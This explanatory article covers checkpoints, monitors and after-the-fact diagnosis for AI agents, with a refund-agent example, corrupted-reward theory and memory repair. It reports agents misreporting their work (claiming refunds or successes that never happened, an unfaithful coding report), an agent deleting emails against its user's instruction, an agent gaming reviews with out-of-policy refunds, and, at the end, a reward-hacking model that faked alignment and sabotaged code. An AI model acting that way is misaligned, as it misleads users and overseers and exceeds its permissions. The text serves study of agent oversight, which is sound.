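# Checking an AI agent's actions before or after they run, and what each does to the feedback it learns from

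## What are checkpoints, monitors, drift and feedback in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing actions, such as calls to software tools, and reading their results. People now let agents change orders, edit code and send email, so they need ways to control what the agents do. A *checkpoint* is a check that must pass before a proposed action runs. A *monitor* is a process that watches the agent's record and raises alarms, without having to approve each action first. *Post-hoc diagnosis* comes last, after the actions have run, when a person or another program goes through the record to work out what went wrong and at which step.

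An agent chooses its next actions based on what it observes, and its developers may later train it on the same observations, so more is at stake than the harm from one bad action. A *feedback signal* is any information that shows the agent or its trainer how good an action was. Feedback is *corrupted* when it differs from the action's true value. Some writers argue that only a checkpoint can prevent this corruption. Whether they are right depends on when each control acts during the agent's work and where the feedback goes next.

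### A refund, step by step

One example is an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) models this well, with a simulated shop that has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders, a written policy, and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the agent must get her explicit confirmation before it files the return. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the benchmark for reliability tests because testers can tell from the final database whether the agent succeeded, and because rules such as refund policies let them measure obedience as well as results.

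One cycle of the agent's work runs like this:

1. The program around the model puts the goal into a prompt: the shop's instructions and policy, the list of tools, and Davis's message.
2. The model forms a plan. It will look up the order, make sure the bottle has arrived, tell Davis the amount, ask her to confirm, and file the return.
3. The model proposes an action by writing a tool call, with the order number, the item number and the payment method to credit. So far the refund is only text.
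4. The program executes the call, and the shop's database changes.
5. The tool sends back a message. The program adds it to the prompt, and this is the agent's observation.
6. The model reads the longer prompt and makes its next choice, either another tool call or a reply to Davis.

Commercial agents follow the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit gives nearly the same sequence. In both, the loop ends when the model produces a response with no tool call.

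Yao and colleagues write step 4 as a function that takes an action *a* and a database state *s* and returns a new state *s′* and an observation *o*. The agent reads *o*, but it can see *s′* only through the observations that further tool calls return. In the benchmark, *o* always corresponds to *s′* because the function is a short piece of deterministic code, but this isn't guaranteed in a real shop's payment system.

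### Where control can act

A checkpoint sits between steps 3 and 4. In Anthropic's toolkit, a developer can register a function, called a hook, that runs before a tool does. The hook can allow the call, block it, change its contents or pass it to a person. If it blocks the refund, no money moves, and the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal is therefore also an observation that affects the agent's next choice.

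A monitor follows the agent's steps during the run. It can stop the agent after a fourth odd refund if its designers gave it that power, but those four refunds have already gone out. Anthropic provides a second hook at one point in the run, between steps 4 and 5. By then the tool has run and the database has changed, but the hook can still replace the tool's output before the model reads it.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) presents SilentGuard, a system that checks each tool result before the agent sees it, using conditions that a correct result must meet. When a result fails, SilentGuard repeats the call and passes on the second result only if it meets the conditions. Where a sufficiently reliable check has failed, SilentGuard withholds the values and flags which ones it could not verify. For an action that changes data, such as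 a refund, the paper proposes reading the record back to look for the change, but its experiments did not include that check. Repeating a refund call might also pay the customer twice. Even so, the design shows that a control that runs too late to stop an action can still keep a bad result from reaching the agent.

After the run, only the record is left to check. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, say such a record may include instructions, documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, messages and final answers. They also warn that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, the refund agent's log may show that it opened the returns policy just before it paid, but that doesn't establish that the policy supported the payment.

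Researchers have no agreed way to divide these moments. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), uses "pre-execution" for checking a complete plan and "runtime" for checking each action just before it runs. Both count as checkpoints here. The review counts 15 studies of pre-execution checks, eight of runtime checks, and six that examine the record afterwards.

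### Three gaps that writers call drift

*Drift* is a growing gap between what an agent was meant to do and what it does. Writers use the word for at least three different gaps, and a control that detects one may miss another.

An agent's actions can differ from its plan. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 63 airline-service runs in which Mistral-Large-3 earned full reward but a language-model judge flagged a breach of procedure. The breach was real in 60 of them. In one, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. A checkpoint could catch this error because both amounts are available before the charge goes through.

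The same gap can widen over a long run. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its instructed goal over time, and found some drift in every agent tested. Later models resist drift better. In the stock-trading simulation of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to their goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when the experimenters started them from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

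An incident from February 2026 shows how an agent can lose its instructions during a run. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent had behaved for weeks on a small test inbox but began deleting emails on her real one, apparently because the rule was lost when the software condensed all that mail to fit the model's working memory. This is a known risk, and Anthropic warns that when its toolkit summarises older messages to free space, specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. When Yue asked about the rule, the agent replied that it remembered and had violated it, which fits this explanation less well, though her question had just supplied the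 rule again. Either way, her instruction was only a sentence in a prompt, and it was not a checkpoint because nothing outside the model enforced it.

An agent's action can also fail to have its intended effect. For example, the agent files a return and the tool reports success, but the order does not change. A *silent failure* of this kind has the wrong effect and raises no error. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) extends the term to cases where a call appears to succeed but returns information that is insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the shortfall.

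Agents are much worse at noticing these failures than open errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents recognized a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems that did not exist at a rate of 26.8%, so both figures overstate how well they detect faults. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with faulty tools ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. These failures began when the agent accepted the bad data the first time it saw it, before any retry.

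An agent can also create this gap in its own report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding, although the search page still requested 100 at a time.

A checkpoint cannot inspect effects that have not happened yet. Its decision can also fail to control what the agent does. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) opens with an example in which a spacecraft operator selects Reject and the system records the decision, but the workflow submits the command anyway.

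The slowest gap to develop is between an agent's current behaviour and its behaviour months ago. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which an agent repeatedly summarises its stored notes until they no longer match the facts. In the shop, "offer store credit to customers whose parcel came late" might become "offer credit to unhappy customers". *Agent Drift* (2026) adds that an agent's outputs return to it as inputs, through conversation history or shared memory, so a small bias can set a precedent for the next response. A checkpoint that judges one refund at a time may pass every one while the average refund rises, so detecting the rise requires comparing many records.

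Checks can also become outdated. In an article for ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, Dhivya Balasubramanian uses "intent drift" to describe a control whose original purpose no longer fits the current threat. Her example is the 2022 breach at Uber, where the login control worked as designed, but an attacker sent a contractor login requests until the contractor approved one.

### Where the feedback goes

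When the refund tool wrongly reports success, the error first affects the next step of the run. As Bolin describes, the program appends the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again. The agent then tells Davis that her money is on its way and closes the case. The false message stops affecting the agent when the run ends, but Davis is still $54.04 short.

Memory carries an error into later runs. If the agent saves a note that this tool works for a certain kind of order, those runs will read the note and may never see the message behind it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* calls one result procedural drift, in which an agent's skills degrade because it keeps reinforcing a poor way of doing a task. The damage lasts until someone finds and removes the note.

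Feedback has its greatest effect in training, where it changes the model itself. Developers already train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *MUA-RL* (2025) does this for agents that talk to users and call tools, and tests them on τ-bench's retail tasks. The benchmark's reward is 1 if the final database matches the correct one and the agent gave the customer the required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 even if it breaks policy by filing a return without the customer's confirmation. Training on this reward would teach the model that confirmation is optional.

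The model then produces the data it will later learn from. Rege (2026) points out in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that when a learner generates its own data, a single observation both updates the learner and changes what data it will collect later. For example, an agent that has learned to skip confirmations will produce more runs without them.

Feedback can also be corrupted even when every tool works. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* retells a CNBC story about a customer-service agent that approved a refund outside company policy. The customer left a good review. The agent's job was to earn good reviews, and it kept approving such refunds for weeks. The reviews were genuine, but they measured customer satisfaction, and nobody had checked whether the refunds were due.

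### The argument for checking first

The argument for checkpoints is that they evaluate an action before it runs. The outcome the agent then observes comes from a choice that has already met a known standard, so the link between choice and outcome stays sound. A monitor or a later diagnosis can explain a failure, but by then the agent has acted on the result, stored it or learned from it, so the explanation can't restore the feedback.

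The popular case for checking an agent's actions before they run contrasts watching a system with controlling it. In *Most AI Governance Is Still Observational*, Ciappa complains that in most organisations "the system executes, and then humans review the outcome", and that good logs of a catastrophe do not prevent it. *The Moment AI Acts, Drift Begins*, another essay in the same newsletter, goes further and argues that once a system has acted, "causality is already lost" and correction comes too late. It recommends separating proposal from commitment. For example, the AI drafts an email and queues it with its reasons, and the system sends it only after a person approves it. Ciappa's firm sells an architecture built on these ideas, and neither essay offers measurements. The second essay still gives monitors a substantial role, since it proposes that drift detection be able to halt execution.

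*Before the Tool Call* (2026) compares today's agents to early multi-user computers that had no standard system of access rights, and proposes authorising every tool call before it runs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls log-based control "purely detective", useful for audit and escalation, and a fallback when actions cannot be intercepted. *Faramesh* (2026) adds that systems which reconstruct events afterwards cannot tell what should have been blocked. That is true of a log alone, but the log-based mode in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* checks the log against policies and flags the actions that broke them.

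These papers mainly defend a claim about prevention that is hard to dispute, since a check that starts after a refund has gone out cannot stop that refund. The claim about feedback is stronger and does not follow from the claim about prevention. A monitor that spots a bad refund a second later is too late to stop the payment, but it may still be in time to keep the result out of the agent's memory and the next training set.

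## Why does finding a fault afterwards not restore the feedback?

The claim about feedback depends on an argument with four premises:

1. To learn which of its choices is better, an agent needs the true value of each choice.
2. The record of a run holds only the observed value.
3. Detecting a fault shows that the observed value and the true value differ, but not by how much.
4. After the run, the record is the only evidence of the true value.

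Detecting a fault after the run therefore does not give the agent, or a developer who trains it on the record, the feedback they need. This conclusion depends on the fourth premise, because anyone who could gather fresh evidence about the outcome might work out the size of the error.

### Two ways to handle a refund

Suppose the shop's agent has two procedures for refund requests, and the shop owes every customer a refund. Procedure A pays only when the order records match the request, and otherwise leaves the ticket open. Procedure B always pays. The agent tries each on 100 tickets. With A, it refunds 90 correctly and leaves 10 open. With B, it refunds 60 correctly, and on the other 40 it sends the wrong amount or credits the wrong card. The log marks a ticket "resolved" whenever a refund goes out.

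| Procedure | Right | Wrong | Left open | True score | Score in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

An agent that learns from the log will prefer B, although A gets 30 more tickets right in every 100. Suppose a reviewer then notices that "resolved" means only that money went out. The reviewer has found a real fault but still can't tell from the log which procedure is better. From the log, the reviewer can work out only that A got at most 90 tickets right and B at most 100. If A had got 50 right and B 95, B would be the better procedure, but the reviewer would see the same log and find the same fault.

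Real agents produce logs like this. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, where an agent finishes by writing a status to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened. Advani also found that the agent claimed to have completed the action in 616 of 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one case, an airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to her card, but the database had no record of it.

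Advani then tried to detect these false claims with a simple text classifier, which picked out the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review. That caught 72% of the false successes, but half of the runs it picked were false alarms, so a trainer who changed every flagged "success" to a failure would spoil about as many correct scores as they fixed. Language models acting as judges did worse. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when Advani gave them the full task specification. Those judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

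A written explanation of a run can repeat a fault without revealing it. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that shifted an agent's readings by 600 megawatts for ten steps, which pushed the agent's own estimate off by as much as 490. A language model explaining the agent's actions kept producing fluent explanations that cited the false readings, justified each action as reasonable, and gave no hint that the readings were wrong. The paper cautions that this does not show that such explainers miss drift in general. The agent's estimate recovered within three steps once the false readings stopped, so the recovery came from sound input and not from the explanation.

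### The corrupted reward channel

The refund problem is an instance of a general result. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model an agent that moves among a finite set of states by choosing actions. Each state *s* has a true reward Ṙ(*s*) between 0 and 1. A corruption function *C*, which can work differently in each state, turns the true reward into an observed one:

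R̂(*s*) = *C*ₛ(Ṙ(*s*))

The agent sees only R̂. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, *C* turns any true reward into 1, while elsewhere it may change nothing. The refund log fits the model if each procedure counts as a state. *C* leaves the reward for procedure A at 0.90 and raises the reward for procedure B from 0.60 to 1.00.

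Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy with the true rewards known from the start. Their impossibility theorem shows that if the true reward function and the corruption function could each be any function, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards and therefore acts the same way in both worlds. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals of true reward that any policy can collect in the first world over *t* steps, and let *G* be what this agent collects. Its regret there is *M* − *G*. In the mirror world it collects *t* − *G*, while the best policy collects *t* − *m*, so its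 regret is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is at least half of *M* − *m*, which is the regret of the worst policy in the first world. Choosing the world where *M* − *m* is largest gives the theorem.

In the mirror shop, A gets 10 tickets in 100 right and B gets 40, but the log is identical to the real shop's. Compared with the better choice, always choosing A loses nothing in the real shop and 0.30 per ticket in the mirror shop, and always choosing B does the reverse. Tossing a coin loses 0.15 per ticket in both, and no rule can guarantee a smaller loss whichever shop it is in.

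The mirror also makes premise 3 precise. In this model, finding the fault means learning that *C* changes some of the rewards. This rules out every world in which all the observed rewards are true, but it doesn't distinguish the real shop from its mirror, because the flag is faulty in both.

The theorem allows any corruption at all, so the observed reward need have no connection with the true one, and Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising for that reason. They then make the problem easier by allowing only a few corrupt states (two, in the proof), letting the agent go to any state and stay there, and making high rewards common. In this setting they compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises its best estimate of the true reward. Both can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of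 states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The second agent does no better because it can't tell which rewards are false, even if it knows how many are. It settles on the state that looks best on the evidence, but that state could be the worst one in a different world that produces the same evidence.

In a small simulation by Everitt and colleagues, an agent moves on a grid with four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. After a million steps, a standard learning algorithm had an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.009. They also tried an agent that explores, picks a state at random from those with high observed reward, and stays in it. Its observed reward was about the same, but its true reward reached 0.77 at the best setting. With only one good tile, its best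 true reward fell to 0.38. Choosing at random between two procedures is a coin toss. Random choice limits the damage when corrupt options are rare among the attractive ones, but it leaves the feedback as false as before.

### Independent reports

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a state inflates its own reward, the agent therefore never gets evidence to the contrary. Everitt and colleagues prove that learning becomes possible again with *decoupled feedback*, meaning feedback on an action that cannot be influenced by executing that action. In their version, an agent in one state receives a report about the reward of another state, picked at random, and a corrupt state is one where the agent receives false reports.

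If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, provided it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. A report from a safe state is true. Without a safe state, the agent takes a majority vote. Of 2*q* + 1 reports on the same state, at most *q* are false, so at least *q* + 1 are true and agree with each other.

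Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary learner sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1, and the learner cannot tell which. With decoupled feedback, the learner gets reports on both states from each state. If both sets of reports give 0 and 1, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt, so 0 and 1 must be right.

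The shop could do the same for one of B's tickets, using the payment provider's statement, the customer's reply to a follow-up email, and a bookkeeper's check of the accounts. If at most one of these is wrong about whether the refund was right, the majority is correct. But if the bookkeeper and the follow-up system both take their answers from the "resolved" flag, a fault in that flag corrupts two of the three reports and the majority is wrong. The limit *q* is an assumption about how the sources are connected, and finding a fault in one source does not show that the assumption holds. Without such a limit, the impossibility result applies again, because the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every source is wrong in the same way.

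Advani's data are weak evidence that independent checking helps in practice. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, false successes made up 3% of failures, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference, since only one set of tasks allowed it.

The theorem requires the reports to be independent of the corruption, but they can arrive after the action runs. A customer's email a week after the refund can meet the condition. Collecting judgements before execution is one way to get independence. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes decoupled approval, which gets independence by asking about a different action from the one the agent takes.

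### Does learning need the true value?

Premise 1 is too strong. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, study games in which a learner sees only a signal related to its losses, never the losses themselves. To find the best choice, the learner needs to estimate the differences between the choices' losses, and it can do this in some games where estimating the losses themselves is impossible. For example, if the refund log understated both procedures by 0.2, the learner could still use it to rank them correctly.

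The learner needs a signal that varies with the outcome. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a spam filter that labels each message and receives the same response whether it was right or wrong. They call this game hopeless, because the total regret grows in proportion to the number of messages. They then add a third option, "don't know", which incurs a fixed loss but reveals what the message was. With this option, the total regret grows no faster than the number of messages to the power 2/3, so the average regret per message shrinks towards zero even if the fixed loss is large. B's refunds are like the filter without the third option, since the flag reads "resolved" in every case. An occasional check, like the third option, would supply the missing signal.

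Training can also survive a good deal of random error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common form of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker marks a model's answers right or wrong. The result depends on *J*, the share of right answers that the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. If *p* is the model's proportion of bad answers, it changes over training as

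d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so *J* alone decides the direction. If it is above zero the bad answers die out, and noise only slows this down. At zero the model makes no progress, and below zero the bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to write Python with deliberately noisy rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of *J* predicted.

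El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, they prove that noise lowers the final accuracy of training as well as its speed. Their result differs because they include a penalty that Rad and colleagues leave out of their basic equation. Developers commonly add this penalty to keep the model close to where it started, and noise weakens the reward relative to it. In one of their tests, a small model scored 74.3% on school mathematics problems when trained with clean rewards, and 62.2% when 30% of wrong answers were rewarded and 40% of right ones were not.

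Neither analysis solves the refund agent's problem. Across both procedures, the flag passes all 150 correct refunds and 40 of the 50 failures, so *J* is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The agent learns to prefer B even though *J* is above zero, because the equation assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of passing. In the shop, all of B's failures pass and none of A's do. Real feedback often has this kind of bias. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), which tested its method on simulated feedback, lists among its limitations that real feedback is delayed and biased towards some errors.

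Premise 1 needs to be weaker, because an agent can learn from false values as long as the errors don't change which choice looks better. The errors in the refund log do change that, so the argument still applies to it.

### Getting the outcome back

More entries of the same kind wouldn't help the reviewer. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers a learner with unlimited data whose feedback still fits several different rewards. No method can then reduce the worst-case error below a certain level. The paper favors collecting additional feedback that rules out some of the candidates, but notes that such feedback may not be available. The shop could try to get past the flag in three ways.

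The information needed to score the tickets might already exist. If the payment ledger and order records are intact, a program can compare each payment with the amount due and the card it should have gone to. It would find 60 correct refunds under B and 90 under A, and score every ticket correctly. Advani could identify the false successes in the same way because τ²-bench, like τ-bench, scores the final database. The method fails if the log omits the relevant facts or if the original fault also affected the ledger.

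Whether a later check finds a fault also depends on what counts as the outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* reports that, according to a language-model judge, 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench scored as successes breached procedure, depending on the model and the task. To catch a breach such as a missing confirmation, the shop would need the transcript as well as the outcome.

If the ledger is no use, the shop can pick 20 tickets at random from each procedure and ask the customers what they received. Suppose the sample matches the true rates, with 18 of A's tickets right and 12 of B's. The standard error of a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.067 for A and 0.110 for B. The difference between the procedures is 0.30, with a standard error of √(0.067² + 0.110²), or about 0.13, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.55. After these 40 checks,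 the shop can conclude that A is probably better, but not precisely by how much. To halve the standard error, it would have to audit four times as many tickets.

An audit like this corrects each procedure's score but not the feedback on each ticket, since the other 160 tickets remain unchecked. The standard error also covers only the error that comes from sampling tickets at random, not from the auditor's mistakes. An auditor who relied on the "resolved" flag would mark all 20 of B's tickets as right, with a standard error of zero. Checking only the tickets that a detector marks as suspicious would also distort the result, because they aren't typical of the rest.

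Audit results can also feed a formula that corrects the rewards in training. El Mansouri and colleagues label part of the data and use it to estimate *ρ*⁺, the rate at which wrong answers pass, and *ρ*⁻, the rate at which right answers fail. They then replace each observed reward *r* with

(*r* − *ρ*⁺) / (1 − *ρ*⁺ − *ρ*⁻)

If the two error rates are correct, the replacement reward equals the true reward on average. The researchers used this method with an existing reward model whose error rates they had to estimate. They estimated the rates from 20% of the training examples and applied the same two rates to every problem. The method raised one small model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 52.5% to 59.2%.

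Using a single pair of rates for both A and B would mislead the shop. Across all 200 tickets, *ρ*⁺ is 0.8 and *ρ*⁻ is 0, so A's score becomes (0.90 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.50 and B's becomes 1.00. Their average, 0.75, is right for the shop as a whole, but B's lead has grown from 0.10 to 0.50. Separate rates would give A a score of 0.90, but for B, *ρ*⁺ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. B's flag never varies, so no calculation can extract information from it, and the shop can use only the auditor's direct count.

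The last option is replay, which means restoring an earlier state, changing one step and running the agent on from there. The shop could set up B's 100 tickets again in a test copy of its systems, have the agent use procedure A instead, and compare the results with what each customer was due. The audit leaves open whether part of the 0.30 gap arose because B happened to get the harder requests, and running both procedures on the same tickets would settle that.

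Replay needs a scoring method that the original fault doesn't affect, because a test copy with the same flag would give B a perfect score again. It also needs a state that the shop can restore and a simulated customer who behaves much as the real one did. If the shop can't go back to a point before the trouble began, it has to start from wherever the agent ended up. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that whether a drifted run can still reach an acceptable result, and what that would take, depends on what the agent did after the drift began.

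If the shop recomputes the outcome from an intact ledger, premise 2 is false, because the record holds more than the observed value. If it runs an audit or a replay, premise 4 is false, because both produce evidence that was not in the record. Independent reports make premise 2 false if the shop already has them on file, and premise 4 false if someone has to collect them. Premise 3 is true in every case, because noticing that the flag was faulty did not measure the error. The shop had to do something further each time, and even then it would have corrected only the scores, not the memory or model weights that the false scores had already changed.

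## Can an agent be repaired after it has learned from corrupted feedback?

Once the refund shop has audited its two procedures, it knows that A is better. Its agent may still choose B, because the old scores remain in its notes or have already changed its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Experiments show that later correction can undo much of this damage, but deleting the corrupted feedback often does little. The repairs that work best need either correct information to replace that feedback or a copy of the agent from before it learned from it.

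### Repairing the current run

The damage is easiest to repair while the agent is still working, when the error exists only in its prompt and in whatever it has just changed. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. They stopped the agent at each point, restored the situation exactly, edited the history, and let a different model continue. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished entries the new model got right.

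A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. The researchers also edited the history to show the agent entering the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. This lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

The two edits differ in apparent source as well as honesty, since the note came as a user's message and the false entry looked like the agent's own work. In a second experiment, on AppWorld, the researchers showed the model a message reporting that a database change had succeeded or failed, and separately controlled whether the change was actually in the database. When the change was missing, the model completed fewer tasks after a success message than after a failure message (28% versus 45%), but when the change was present, it completed more (49% versus 38%).

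A late diagnosis can therefore still help the refund agent during a run, as long as it is added as a truthful note. If a program instead edits the history to show the right refund while the money is still on the wrong card, the agent has no reason to fix the payment.

### Repairing stored memory

Stored notes can do more harm because agents tend to repeat them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that save past tasks with their outputs and use the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. One answers questions about health records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its errors.

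The researchers compared several rules for what to store. An agent could keep only its starting examples, add everything it did, add what a language model judged to be good, or add only outputs that matched the known answer. The last rule stood in for a careful human reviewer. They also tried deleting a record later if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

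| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| What a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| What a language model approves, with later deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| What matches the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| What matches the known answer, with later deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

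Filtering by the known answer beat every other storage rule for all three agents. Later deletion raised scores by up to four points when it also used the known answers. With the language model as judge, deletion lowered the network agent's score by more than seven points, probably because a judge that makes mistakes also deletes good records. Xiong and colleagues never tried deletion on an unfiltered memory, so the study doesn't show how much it could repair the damage from storing everything.

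The filter in this study ran after the agent had acted and controlled only what went into memory, so it was not a checkpoint. The results favour checking before storage, but they don't show whether a check before execution would have done any better.

A later clean-up also has to find everything derived from the bad record. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can remain after the rule that introduced it is deleted. Suppose the refund agent stores the rule "always pay at once", follows it on the next 50 tickets, and stores those runs too. When it later looks through its runs for lessons, it finds 50 quick payments marked "resolved" and may write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule leaves the 50 runs in place, and any new rules the agent drew from them. Someone could delete those too, and the paper does not call the damage irreversible.

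The paper's evidence on timing is more limited than Xiong and colleagues' evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, having GPT-5.5 assess each new rule before storing it raised an agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. Another method, which pruned its worst-performing rules every second round, did better than plain rule storage in one of six comparisons, equally well in one, and worse in four. That method also wrote and retrieved its rules differently, so the pruning may not have caused the worse results.

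In the design that did best on average, the agent stores its raw runs rather than rules. It works out advice for a task when it needs some, then discards the advice. This design averaged 59.9% across nine settings, compared with 49.0% for an agent that stored rules.

Raw runs are useful for repair too, because a summary can go wrong even when the feedback was right. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 built up a memory from correct solutions to puzzles. With that memory, it failed on 54% of a set of puzzles it had previously solved with no memory. Checking the agent's actions would not have prevented this, because the errors came from the summarising. A team can write new summaries from the original runs only if it kept them.

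Deleting a bad note may also leave the agent without information it needs. *StateWise* (2026) compared correct, corrupted and missing versions of one memory record in 150 cases. Removing the corrupted record reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information required for the task. In a small test in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, an agent attempting 30 AppWorld tasks succeeded 20% of the time with faulty rules, 23% with no rules, and 40% with correct ones. Deleting the faulty rules would therefore have raised the success rate by three percentage points, compared with 20 for correcting them.

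A false record does less harm when the agent has other evidence to consult. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted facts in an agent's memory and found that 80% of them remained at the end of the dialogue. These distorted facts raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

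A faulty note and its consequences can be repaired together. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a record already identified as faulty and traces which claims, tool calls and later notes relied on it. The method keeps the ones that have independent support, disables the unsupported notes, and reruns only the steps that the final answer depends on.

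In 150 test cases from shopping, travel and customer support, this method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. It also kept every sound memory. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred 26.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the language model's repairs, which redid more of the work. The method also needs software that logs which notes feed into which steps as the agent works, because without that log a business would have to guess.

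If an agent's memory never deletes anything, the only remedy is to add true records to try to outweigh the false ones. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents that answer from this kind of memory and write their answers back into it. Most runs ended with a memory that was either nearly clean or almost entirely false, and the first few steps largely determined which. The timing of verified facts mattered more than their number. A filter that admitted only consistent answers made things worse because it favoured the false majority. Checking answers before they are stored doesn't help if the check takes its standard from the corrupted memory.

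### Repairing the model itself

Once training on corrupted feedback has changed an agent's weights, they contain no separate entry that can be deleted to undo the damage. The most direct evidence on this kind of damage concerns *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designer did not want. For example, a coding agent might make a program exit before its tests run, so that no test can fail.

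In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

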